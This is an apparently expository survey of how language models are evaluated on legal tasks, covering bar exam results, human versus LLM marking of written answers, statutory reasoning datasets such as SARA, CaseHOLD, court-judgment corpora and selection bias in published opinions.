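Newer models score so high on multiple choice that the argument about percentiles matters much less. Descrybe, a legal research startup, gave the 200 questions of an NCBE practice exam to three leading models of late 2025. ChatGPT 5.2 got 187 right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 177, according to LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026). The error count in LawNext's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026) implies 184 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4's best result,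 79.5%, matched the 95th percentile of July candidates, so scores between 88.5% and 93.5% would put all three models above almost everyone who sits the exam.

Descrybe ran the test to promote its own product, which answered all 200 questions correctly. Each system answered each question once. The company concedes that the questions, which NCBE sells, may have been in the training data of any of the systems, including its own. That could explain part of the scores, but it is less likely to explain the rise since GPT-4, whose developers could have collected the same kind of material.

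Indian exams show a similar pattern. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers' average on all four multiple-choice exams, by about 20 marks on the entrance test for Delhi's lower judiciary. But on written papers in practice and procedure, five graders gave Gemini's answers an average of 68 and the human answers 82. On advocacy and ethics, both averaged about 72.

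### Written answers and their markers

The clearest test of a model on a written legal exam comes from Poland, where the National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates for the Chamber answer 50 single-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. The judgment is worth 100 points, and passing requires 50 points and no fundamental errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 exam shortly after the human candidates sat it. The team did not know the questions beforehand, kept to the same time limits and submitted each model's first output unedited. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search a database of statutes, commentary and earlier rulings.

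The official examining committee marked the judgments. Karp and colleagues also gave them to GPT-4o, with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark them as an examiner would.

| Model | Single-choice test | Judgment, marked by the committee | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 70% | 8 | 85 |

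Claude's score of 40% understates its knowledge, because a limit on requests let it answer only 30 questions, of which it got 20 right. On the judgments, all three models failed by a wide margin. The committee gave each model zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o, the automatic marker, gave each 28. The committee and GPT-4o also ranked different papers first. The committee's marks span 29 points and GPT-4o's span five, so GPT-4o barely separated the papers that the committee ranked first and last.

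The committee's comments explain the gap. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. Claude cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 resolved a legal problem that the facts did not raise, and supported its answer with rulings on other subjects. Its text still had the form and tone of a real judgment, and one comment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully." GPT-4o's marks for style were close to the committee's, but it seems to have let the same polish raise its marks for substance.

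The study covers only one case and three models from the first half of 2025, and the committee probably knew that machines had written the papers, so the marks are weak evidence about newer models. The failure of the automatic marker is stronger evidence, since GPT-4o was given the correct analysis and still missed errors that any specialist would see. Fan and colleagues got better agreement on LEXam by refining the instructions with lawyers and taking the lowest of three models' marks.

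The single-choice test also gives a small check on whether the models had seen the exam questions in training. Without search, GPT-4.1 scored 77.9% on 249 public questions from earlier years and 72% on 50 new ones from 2025. Claude fell from 69.5% to 64% and Bielik from 65.9% to 64%. Drops of this size on 50 questions could easily be chance, so they aren't evidence that the models had memorised the old exams. With the full search system, which the team had tuned on the old questions, GPT-4.1 fell much further, from 88.4% to 74%. The committee told the team that the 2025 questions differed in difficulty, which may explain some of this drop.

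Human markers are also an imperfect standard. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares the marks that human examiners and language models gave to essays from Thailand's bar exam. Three examiners gave one essay 1, 7 and 8. The essay reached the right conclusion and relied on good faith, but it did not name section 1023/1, the provision that decides the case. One examiner considered the omission nearly fatal, while another accepted that the reasoning implied the provision. Three language models gave the same essay 5.5, 5.5 and 6, close to the human average of 5.3. The models look more consistent than the examiners on this essay, but so would a marker that always gives middling marks.

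These results matter for the strongest recent claim about written exams. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models reached the admission threshold of Taiwan's bar exam on written answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came first, and its score, like those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, approached the average for admitted candidates. Two language models marked the answers. The finding may well be right, since the models are newer than those in the Polish study, but it needs to be checked against human marks on at least a sample of the answers. The benchmark also shows that multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to performance on written questions. Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o were within three percentage points of each other on the multiple-choice questions, but Qwen3-235B was clearly ahead on the written ones.

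### Is a bar exam a fair test of legal skill?

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, object that "it is not a lawyer's job to answer bar exam questions all day." Their concern is construct validity, or whether a test measures what people take it to measure. On their account, the bar exam gives too much weight to knowledge of legal subjects and too little to practical skills, which are harder to examine. Language models are best at subject knowledge, so this bias favours them more than it favours people.

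Martinez adds that the UBE tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model knows the law that applies to a client in Ohio. Human candidates must also take the exam without books, but a model has been trained on much of the relevant text, so it is in effect taking an open-book exam.

One defence of using bar exams as benchmarks is that society already uses them to license lawyers. NCBE (2026) notes that the highest court of each US jurisdiction has authority over who may practise, and most of those courts have chosen the UBE. Its stated purpose is to test what every lawyer should be able to demonstrate before getting a licence. If a score of 270 is enough to protect the public in Texas from incompetent graduates, critics need to explain why it isn't enough for a machine.

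No court relies on the exam alone. American candidates have usually spent three years at law school, and state authorities check their character. Poland's Chamber requires a law degree, an earlier professional qualification and at least five years of relevant experience before anyone may sit its exam. The exam is a final check on people who already have other evidence in their favour. People who have the abilities it tests also tend to have others it doesn't test, such as noticing that a client has left something out. The dispute is about whether the same is true of models.

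For older models, a pass on the multiple-choice part was often a poor guide to how well they could write. Among first-time candidates, GPT-4 ranked at the 79th percentile on multiple choice and the 42nd on written work. GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the Polish questions correctly but then wrote a judgment that used no legal provision properly. A person with the same multiple-choice score would have been more likely to write well. The Taiwanese results suggest that the gap has since narrowed, but models did the marking.

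The performance test sets tasks that a beginning lawyer should be able to do, according to the Texas Board of Law Examiners' *Scoring and Weighting the Texas Bar Exam (UBE)*. A candidate might be given notes of a client interview, a lease, some letters and two court decisions, and asked to write a memorandum on whether the client can end the lease. NCBE usually sets the tasks in an invented state with its own statutes and cases, so memorised law is of little use and source exposure matters much less than it does for the MBE. The test mostly measures whether the candidate can pick out the relevant facts, extract a rule from the supplied cases and apply it in a usable document.

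The performance test is still easier than practice. The file is already assembled, and the work fits into 90 minutes. Candidates cannot ask the client about a missing date, and the library contains the relevant cases, which a lawyer would have to find. The test also needs expert markers, so benchmark builders mostly avoid it. The part of the UBE that most resembles legal work counts for the least in the human exam and for almost nothing in AI benchmarks. Even in the GPT-4 simulation, the headline score of 140 combines the performance tasks with the essays.

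### Old questions and new exams

NCBE sells retired questions, and companies that coach candidates license them or write imitations. Both kinds usually come with the correct answer and an explanation, so a preparation book that ends up in training data exposes the questions and their answers, just as Glannon's study guide would. Candidates also spread the questions, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that a user who types exam questions into ChatGPT may supply them to a later round of training. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the exam questions it tested the model on, but outsiders don't have access to that data.

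NCBE's licence terms make the problem harder to study. Martinez and Descrybe both bought their questions from NCBE or its resellers, and anyone who wants to repeat their tests has to do the same. MMLU's law questions, by contrast, are public, so anyone can inspect them and any developer can train on them.

New questions would avoid this, but some are now drafted with AI. In February 2025 California replaced the MBE with its own questions. The State Bar later disclosed that its testing consultant, ACS Ventures, had drafted 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions with the help of AI. Kaplan, a test-preparation company, had written 100, and the other 48 came from an exam for first-year law students. The exam also had serious technical failures, and California returned to the multistate format in July 2025, as Daily Journal's *Six law schools record perfect bar pass rates in July* (2026)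 notes. Questions drafted by a language model are a doubtful source for a benchmark even when they are new, because their wording and answers may reflect what such models tend to produce. A high score could then come partly from agreement between models.

The American bar exam is also changing. According to FindLaw, critics had complained for years that it tested obscure doctrine more than lawyering. NCBE, which writes the exam, responded with the NextGen UBE. Ten jurisdictions held the first one in July 2026, and 2,640 people completed it, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). The new exam covers seven skills, including legal research, client counselling and negotiation. With this design, NCBE partly concedes the objection about construct validity.

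NCBE plans to hold the old exam for the last time in February 2028. Old MBE questions will still be available to benchmark builders, but no new candidates will sit them, so the human comparison will slowly go out of date. The new exam is a less convenient replacement. Its scale runs from 500 to 750, and most of the pass marks in NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* are between 610 and 620. NCBE reports only a combined score, without separate results for sections or question types, so a builder who tests a model on the multiple-choice items alone will have no human score to compare with the result.

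## Questions built on statutes

Statutes are free to copy, unlike bar questions, but they don't include cases or answers. The prompt usually contains the text of a provision, a short made-up case and a question whose answer follows from the provision. Because the model is given the rule, the question should test rule application and depend little on recall.

### SARA

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) introduced the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), the most widely used tax-law dataset of this kind, in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. They took nine sections of the US Internal Revenue Code, on matters such as tax rates, marital status, dependants and deductions. They cut narrow provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, and made sure that no section referred to anything outside the nine, which left about 16 pages.

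For each subsection they wrote two short cases, one in which it applies and one in which it doesn't, and a law professor checked that the cases were plausible. This produced 276 yes-or-no items. To make another 100 items, they combined pairs of cases, removed the contradictions by hand and asked how much tax a person owed in a given year.

"A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering" also translates all its statutes and cases into Prolog, a programming language in which the computer derives what follows from stated facts and rules. The sentence "Alice and Bob got married on January 24th, 1993" becomes four statements: there is a marriage, Alice is a party to it, Bob is a party to it, and it began on that date. A single query returns the answer, and the program gets all 376 cases right. The program shows that each answer follows from the supplied text and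 a few background assumptions, such as that a marriage ends when a spouse dies, whereas an examiner's answer key rests on the examiner's authority. However, only experts can write such a program.

### One case, asked two ways

Section 1(c)(2) in SARA sets the tax for an unmarried person with taxable income above $22,100 but no higher than $53,500 at $3,315 plus 28% of the income above $22,100. Suppose Dana is unmarried and had a taxable income of $30,000 in 2017.

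A yes-or-no item might ask whether section 1(c)(2) applies to Dana for 2017. The answer is yes, because $30,000 lies between the two limits. In the matching case Dana has $60,000, and the answer is no. Because every "yes" case has a "no" partner, a model that always answers "yes" will get exactly half of these items right. A model that guesses at random will get about half right.

A computation item would ask how much tax Dana owes for 2017:

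1. Her income above $22,100 is $30,000 − $22,100 = $7,900.
2. 28% of $7,900 is $2,212.
3. Her tax is $3,315 + $2,212 = $5,527.

SARA's tax amounts range from $0 to over $2.2 million, so a random guess would almost never be exactly right. Asking for the amount also reveals mistakes that the yes-or-no question can miss. A model that took 28% of Dana's whole income would answer $8,400, and one that left out the fixed sum would answer $2,212, but either could still have answered correctly that section 1(c)(2) applies.

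This advantage depends on strict marking. Holzenberger and colleagues accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one or within $5,000 of it, whichever margin was larger, so any answer between $527 and $10,527 would have been accepted in Dana's case. Under that rule, a program that always answered $11,023 was marked correct on 4 of the 20 test computations.

In 2020, BERT and a version trained on legal text did no better than guessing on the yes-or-no test items, scoring between 48% and 55%. Supplying the statute made little difference.

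### The GPT-4 demonstration

In the livestream that launched GPT-4, OpenAI's presenter pasted in about 16 pages of tax code and seven sentences about a married couple, Alice and Bob. GPT-4 calculated their 2018 tax as $10,597.68, and OpenAI presented the figure as correct. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) showed that both texts came from SARA. The seven sentences matched one SARA case exactly, including a percent sign that marks a comment in Prolog.

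The figure was wrong under the law of 2018. Alice and Bob earned $78,981 between them and took a standard deduction of $24,000, which left $54,981 of taxable income. The two sets of rates then give very different results:

| | SARA's edited statutes | Actual law for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate | 15% of the first $36,900 = $5,535 | 10% of the first $19,050 = $1,905 |
| Higher rate | 28% of the remaining $18,081 = $5,062.68 | 12% of the remaining $35,931 = $4,311.72 |
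| Tax | $10,597.68 | $6,216.72 |

Holzenberger's shortened version of the tax code kept the larger standard deduction for 2018 to 2025 but left out the lower rates for the same years. The 2020 paper warned that SARA's answers would differ from those under current law. SARA lists $10,598 as the answer to this case, which is probably why OpenAI thought GPT-4 had got it right.

The file had been free to download since 2020, with the answer three lines below the facts, so GPT-4 could have trained on it. But GPT-4's answer included cents, while the file's answer is rounded to the dollar. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues put the missing rates back into the prompt, GPT-4 gave the correct $6,216.72. It was probably calculating from the text in its prompt, and OpenAI mistakenly treated a benchmark's answer key as the law.

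Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 376 cases. It got 67% of the yes-or-no questions right, and 31 of its 100 computations came within a dollar of the correct answer. The researchers read its reasoning in the 22 computations that were off by at least 10% and found that it had misread the statutes every time but made no arithmetic errors. In ten cases, for example, it denied people a personal exemption for years before 2018, although the text removes the exemption only from 2018 to 2025.

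Newer models do much better. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the yes-or-no items and 82% for GPT-5.1 on exact computations, but it also reports signs that models had trained on SARA.

### Invented statutes

Even with the statute in the prompt, a model may rely partly on what it learned about the real statute in training. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) gave GPT-3 the text of SARA's nine sections without their numbers, and it correctly identified eight.

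"Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?" (Blair-Stanek et al., 2023) includes a test on computer-generated statutes about nonsense words, so that GPT-3 could not answer from memory. One of these statutes defines an "infarber" in subsection (a) as any "purentiable" or "digirderasters". Subsection (b) lists two kinds of purentiable, and subsection (c) lists two kinds of digirderasters, one of which is an "artion". GPT-3 was told that Emma is an artion and asked whether subsection (b) applies to her. It doesn't, because artions come under (c). GPT-3 correctly reasoned that an artion is a type of digirderasters, but then concluded that (b) applied.

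The researchers made the statutes harder by adding terms to each definition or adding levels of definition. They tested GPT-3 with either zero or two solved examples, on question sets where guessing would score 50%.

| Terms in each definition | Levels | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 78% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 70% | 98% |
| 4 | 2 | 69% | 97% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 87% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 81% |

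When GPT-3 was given no examples, nearly all its errors were like the one about Emma, where it applied a provision that didn't apply. It did about equally well when the same definitions were written as plain numbered sentences, so the legal layout did not cause the errors. The phrasing of the question mattered more, with accuracy on the simplest statutes ranging from 52% to 77% across seven versions. With two examples, GPT-3 got a perfect score on those statutes, so it may often have misunderstood what "applicable" meant. The errors that remained on the three-level statutes are better evidence that it had trouble following rules. Even these statutes were far simpler than real legislation, with no exceptions or negations.

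*BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) then tested a more basic skill, finding a passage from its citation. In short invented statutes, GPT-4 quoted the right text 97% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 99%. But Claude's accuracy fell to 33% when the prompts were up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) long. A model answering a question about a long act could therefore fail because it can't find the relevant subsection. Both models are now old, and Claude may have been trained on the test, which was online before its training cutoff.

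The same study measured how often models quote a statute from memory instead of from the text they are given. It changed one detail in a real federal provision, such as "and" to "or", and asked for the provision's exact text. GPT-4-turbo returned the old wording in 44 of 1,000 attempts and GPT-4o in 10. The error is rare, but a lawyer who pastes in a newly amended section would have little reason to suspect it.

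### Housing Statute QA

SARA is small because its creators had to write every case by hand. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025), which also introduced Bar Exam QA, avoided this work by reusing a database of eviction law published by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. Legally trained researchers and students had searched each jurisdiction's law for the answers to a set of questions and recorded the statutes that supported them. The database covers more than fifty jurisdictions, so one question can supply dozens of items.

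Zheng and colleagues kept the yes-or-no questions and split each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no ones. For example, a question about which of five kinds of landlord the law regulates became five questions, including whether the law explicitly regulates corporate landlords. The resulting dataset, Housing Statute QA, has 6,853 questions linked to the relevant statutes and 9,297 without links, in total about 43 times as many items as SARA.

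These questions contain no invented case. A typical one is whether Alabama law specifies defences for tenants facing eviction. This is a realistic research question, but it tests whether a model can find and read a provision and requires little or no application of the law to facts.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 48% of the questions correctly without any statute, 72% with a passage from a search tool and 78% with the correct statutes. Search had hardly helped the same model on bar questions, perhaps because a housing statute often answers the question directly, while a bar question also requires the model to apply the rule to a set of facts. The survey's answers were already public, but GPT-4o-mini's score of 48% without statutes suggests that it had not learned many of them.

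Flaws in the dataset may explain some of the 22% of wrong answers that remained. The survey's citations are for its original questions, so the statutes attached to a question about corporate landlords may deal only with mobile homes.

### Clear rules and tidy facts

A reader can check an answer against a statute only if the statute is clear, so Holzenberger and colleagues edited SARA to remove ambiguity. Real statutes contain many ambiguities. For example, Blair-Stanek and colleagues cite *Nix v. Hedden*, in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were "vegetables" under a customs law. No program could have derived the answer from the text. PLAT, a Korean benchmark that *LLMs4All* reviews, uses ambiguous standards. It asks whether a tax penalty was legitimate when, for instance, a taxpayer's responsibility conflicts with the protection of legitimate expectations. PLAT takes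 its cases from court precedents because a statute alone cannot settle such questions.

SARA's facts are also as neat as those in a teacher's question, since each case is about four sentences long and contains what the rule requires. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) is closer to practice because models must complete 51 whole tax returns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the original test, got 81% of the lines right but only 32% of the returns, since one wrong line makes the whole return wrong. *Law And Order* (October 2026) reported 38% for OpenAI's GPT-6 on returns for the 2025 tax year.

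The difference from the 82% on SARA overstates the gap in legal skill, partly because models often calculated tax from percentages instead of using the official lookup table for tax returns, which made their answers slightly wrong. More lenient marking raised Gemini's score to 52%. But models also failed on the eligibility rules for the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which SARA doesn't test because its nine sections include no credits.

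### Stale answer keys

Answer keys built on statutes can go out of date, as may have happened with the older Zurich exams. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) compared the law cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law in force in September 2026. In 51% of the decisions, at least one cited provision had changed or disappeared. Their earlier benchmark used the statutes of 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations were out of date, including one to the section on the age of marriage.

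One benchmark case concerns a woman who died without a spouse, children or living parents. Her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund, and in 2014 the court refused because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. In 2015 the legislature added them. A model that relies on the current text will answer that the sister can claim, which is correct under current law but does not match the answer key.

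Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 13 models, marking their answers out of ten. Models scored 0.25 lower on average when given the current text of an amended provision instead of the text the court had applied. The drop was 0.45 where the amendment had changed the rule and not just the wording. Such small average drops can hide many reversed answers, because most of the marks are for reasoning and citations, which the change may not affect.

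They also audited 53 legal benchmarks, including SARA and Housing Statute QA. Of these, 44 cite statutes in their answers and nine record which version they used, but none grades models on the version. The risk varies. SARA supplies its own statutory text, so its answer key stays correct as long as nobody mistakes that text for current law. Housing Statute QA mostly relies on statutes from 2021. If a state has since changed its eviction rules, a model that answers from memory using the new law will score lower than one using the old law.

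Models sometimes apply outdated law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions on two long-settled areas of Indian contract law, but only 7 of 10 on remedies, which Parliament had reformed in 2018. Ten questions are too few to establish much, though the errors tended to match the pre-reform law.

Amendments can also supply new test items. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a method that uses German provisions amended after the tested models' training cutoff. A language model checks that the amendment changed something substantive, such as a deadline or a threshold, and then writes a case that takes place after the change. A tested model can't reliably answer without the new text. If the tester supplies it, the item tests whether the model can apply a statute it could not have memorised, at least until developers train later models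 on it.

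## Questions built from published judgments

A judgment, unlike a statute, contains a real dispute and a court's answer to it. Where courts write in a predictable form, a program can extract that answer and turn judgments into thousands of test items with almost no work by lawyers.

### CaseHOLD

When American judges cite an earlier case, they often add its holding in brackets, as in "(holding that a verbal lease is valid)". In *Assessing Self-Supervised Learning for Law and the CaseHOLD Dataset* (2021), Zheng, Guha and colleagues used these brackets to build CaseHOLD, short for Case Holdings On Legal Decisions. Their program worked in three steps:

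1. It searched American case law for citations followed by a bracketed holding.
2. It cut out the holding and kept the surrounding passage as the question.
3. It added four wrong options, which were holdings from other citations with similar wording.

The program scored the similarity of two holdings from 0 to 1 by the words they share and rejected any candidate above 0.75, presumably because a near-copy of the right answer would also be right. This produced over 53,000 questions, including a test set of 5,314, on which random guessing scores 20%.

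The low cost also affects which skills a builder can test. Zheng and colleagues argue that because lawyers' time is expensive, people have mostly paid for labels on tasks that older software already did well, where they could count on a return. Their example is a set of 2,400 sentences that attorneys at Casetext labelled for whether each overruled a precedent. A simple older model scored 0.91 out of 1 on this set.

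Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, reproduces a typical CaseHOLD item. The passage comes from a judgment about the US Coast Guard's power to board American ships. The court explains that the Coast Guard may stop a ship to inspect its documents without any suspicion of wrongdoing, and may carry out a more intrusive search if it has reasonable suspicion. For the second point it cites *United States v. Wright-Barker*, a 1986 appeals decision, and the bracket after that citation is missing. The options, in short, are:

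1. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, applies to a forfeiture statute.
2. The Fourth Amendment binds the states as well as the federal government.
3. Satellite monitoring of a defendant does not violate the Fourth Amendment.
4. A rule requiring reasonable suspicion for searches on the high seas satisfies the Fourth Amendment.
5. Prisoners keep some protection against unreasonable strip searches.

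Option 4 is correct, and all eight models that Arvin tested chose it. The program did find similar wording, since all five options concern the same amendment. But only option 4 mentions the sea, so a reader who has never heard of *Wright-Barker* can get this right.

Automatic extraction makes other items hard by producing answer options that mean little outside the judgments they came from. On a footnote about telephone charges, Arvin's models split between three of the five options. One option was that an unnamed doctrine "does not apply in such circumstances", and another was that the court held "the same" for some other plaintiffs. The answer key may also contain errors. All eight models gave the same answer on 2,165 of the test questions, and the key gives a different one on about 170 of those. A lawyer checking the key could start with these 170 or so questions.

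### Fitting a holding to a passage

Zheng and colleagues compare CaseHOLD to a standard exercise in which first-year law students learn to identify and restate the holding of a case. Students doing that exercise read the case, whereas a model answering a CaseHOLD item sees only a paragraph by a later judge who relied on the case, and has to choose the option that fits the paragraph. The answer key also records only what that judge took from the case, which may be one of several holdings or a loose account of one.

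A model may know the case from its training data, and the item would then test recall. *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, given only the citations for a sample of 406 items, still picked the right holding 74% of the time. However, replacing the case names in the full passages with invented ones lowered models' scores by only a few points.

Scores have risen since 2021. Demir trained the legal version of BERT that Zheng and colleagues had released, and it answered 75.7% of the test questions correctly, while Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 88.2% without special training. Published scores are not always comparable, because LexGLUE, the collection of seven legal tasks, includes a version of CaseHOLD that leaves out short passages and has only 3,900 test questions.

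### When the right holding is missing

Choosing the best of five options is easier than judging whether any of them is right, and a lawyer checking a citation usually needs to do the latter. Demir tested this ability by changing CaseHOLD. In 1,670 of the 5,314 test items, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. He also added a sixth option to every item, stating that the court had cited the case for none of the listed holdings.

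He compared six generative models, which write their answers as text, with four "decision models", a type introduced in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option. The table shows four of the generative models and two of the decision models.

| Model | Correct on the original items | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
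| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev (decision model) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

The six generative models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no correct holding. Choosing at random among the six options would give a rate of 83%. Accuracy on the original items is a poor guide to this error rate. Gemini and pplx-decider were equally accurate on those items, but pplx-decider picked a wrong holding 1.5 times as often as Gemini when there was no correct one. Jev was the most cautious, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings.

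In one altered item, a court refuses to introduce a remedy that seems fairer to the appellant in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*. The substituted holding is about people who fail to raise a claim or pursue a remedy in time. All six generative models chose this holding, while three of the four decision models chose "none".

In that example, someone who has not read *Bernal* could reasonably think the substitute fits, and the item offers no way to check. Flaws like this probably explain some of the wrong picks, but they cannot explain all of them, because the rates differ so much between models that answered identical questions. The generative models were also mostly small, cheap versions running at their lowest reasoning setting, so the rates may overstate how often the strongest models would make this mistake.

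### Other collections from courts

Other courts write their judgments differently, which lets benchmark builders extract other kinds of label. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) reuses those cases and adds US Supreme Court opinions. *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) uses Chinese criminal judgments, and *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (Östling, Sargeant and colleagues, 2023) collects British judgments.

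| Collection | Size | What the labels record | Who or what supplied them |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | About 11,500 cases | Whether the state violated the Convention, which articles, and the case's importance from 1 to 4 | The Court's own database |
| US Supreme Court, in LexGLUE | 7,800 opinions | One of 14 subject areas, such as criminal procedure | The Supreme Court Database, a research project |
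| CAIL2018 | 2,676,075 cases | Charge (202 kinds), article of the criminal law (183) and prison term | A program that read the result section |
| Cambridge Law Corpus | 258,146 cases, 638 of them labelled | Who won, and what the court ordered | Four lawyers, supervised by a law professor |

Most of these labels test whether a model can predict a court's decision from the facts, but the Supreme Court labels only identify a case's topic. LexGLUE's other tasks use EU legislation, contract clauses and websites' terms of service.

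CAIL2018 is the largest because Chinese criminal judgments follow a standard layout, with separate parts for the facts and the result. Xiao and colleagues started from 5.7 million documents on the Supreme People's Court's public website. They kept only judgments, and dropped every case with more than one defendant and every charge that occurred fewer than 30 times. The remaining cases are still very unevenly distributed, with ten charges accounting for 79% of them. One simple model assigned the right charge in 97.6% of cases, but it found only 21% of the cases for each charge when averaged equally across the 202 charges, because it had mostly learned to recognise the common crimes.

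The organisers of a competition on this data also took an early precaution against contamination. According to *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018), they waited until every team had submitted its final model, then tested the models on 35,922 newly published cases collected after the submissions, so no model could have trained on them. Doing the same with an existing collection requires the date of each decision. LexGLUE's European and Supreme Court cases have dates, so Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues could train models on the older cases and test them on the newer ones. CaseHOLD has no dates, which makes it hard to identify the items that postdate a model's training cutoff.

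British judges follow no common template. A judgment may contain several judges' separate opinions, and the sentence that states the outcome can take almost any form. Östling and colleagues therefore needed lawyers to mark the outcomes by hand. The lawyers labelled about one case in 400, and about one in 200 sentences in those cases stated the outcome. Their corpus has since grown to around 320,000 cases, according to *Topic Classification of Case Law Using a Large Language Model* (2024).

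Language models can now do some of this labelling. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the results of 32,030 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal. A human expert labelled a further 1,128 claims for the test set, working from the full judgments. This saves most of the labour and keeps the language model's errors out of the test labels.

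### Which disputes end in a published judgment

Even the largest of these collections contains a selected sample of disputes. Many lawsuits settle, which leaves no judgment to include. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* notes that US district courts, where federal cases begin, decide most of them without a written opinion, often on procedural grounds and rarely after a trial.

Siegelman and Donohue, in *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, compared employment discrimination cases with and without published opinions in 1990 and warned researchers against treating the published ones as typical. Thirty years later, Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020), in *Mapping the Iceberg*, measured the difference using data on litigation by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces discrimination law at work. They compared what a researcher would see in three sources:

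- published opinions only;
- all opinions on Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases;
- PACER, the federal courts' electronic record system, which includes the list of every step in a case.

The three sources differed greatly in how many cases and motions (requests for a ruling) they included. The choice of source could also change the conclusions, including how often each side won and whether judges appointed by different political parties behaved differently. Boyd and colleagues concluded that researchers will often need the full list of steps in a case to describe these courts accurately.

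Appeals courts write more, but they publish selectively. In the federal system, "published" opinions bind later courts and "unpublished" ones do not, even if both are online. McAlister, in *Downright Indifference*, puts unpublished decisions at nearly 90% of the federal appeals courts' work. Many are short and perfunctory, and they routinely include decisions in appeals by people too poor to pay for a lawyer.

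Some of these decisions are hard to find. A 2002 law requires federal courts to post all their opinions, published or not, online in searchable form (*Legal Information Report 2007-1*, 2007). But *Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) found that at least a quarter of the decisions that courts reported making on the merits were missing from Westlaw and Lexis in most federal appeals circuits. Britain has a similar gap. Östling and colleagues cite a study in which only 55% of 5,408 administrative court judgments from 2015 to 2020 appeared on BAILII, the main free website for British case law.

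Published opinions are not a random sample either. *The Problem of Data Bias* (Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore, 2020) analysed the text of more than 150,000 published federal appeals opinions and found strong evidence of bias in which cases courts publish. *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status* (Varsava, 2024) found that, other things being equal, courts were more likely to publish opinions by men than by women, and opinions by white judges than by Black judges. Later courts also cited opinions by women and Black judges less often. CaseHOLD takes its answers from citations, so it probably under-represents these judges' holdings.

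How much the selection of published cases matters depends on the question. A CaseHOLD item tests whether a model can match a passage to the right holding, and a passage from a routine unpublished decision would test much the same skill. Selection matters more when a model must predict who won. If one side wins 60% of published cases but 30% of all disputes, a model that has learned the first figure will give a client bad advice, and a test made only of published cases will not reveal the error. Selection can also change the kinds of legal work a benchmark covers. Courts tend to publish decisions that develop the law, whereas much of a lawyer's day is spent on disputes about facts where the law is settled.

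### Filings and evidence

A judgment is only one document in the court record, and a judge writes it after the parties have presented their evidence and arguments. A lawyer starts with a client's account, a contract, some emails and perhaps a letter from the other side. A benchmark that tested how lawyers use such material would need the filings and the evidence as well as the judgment.

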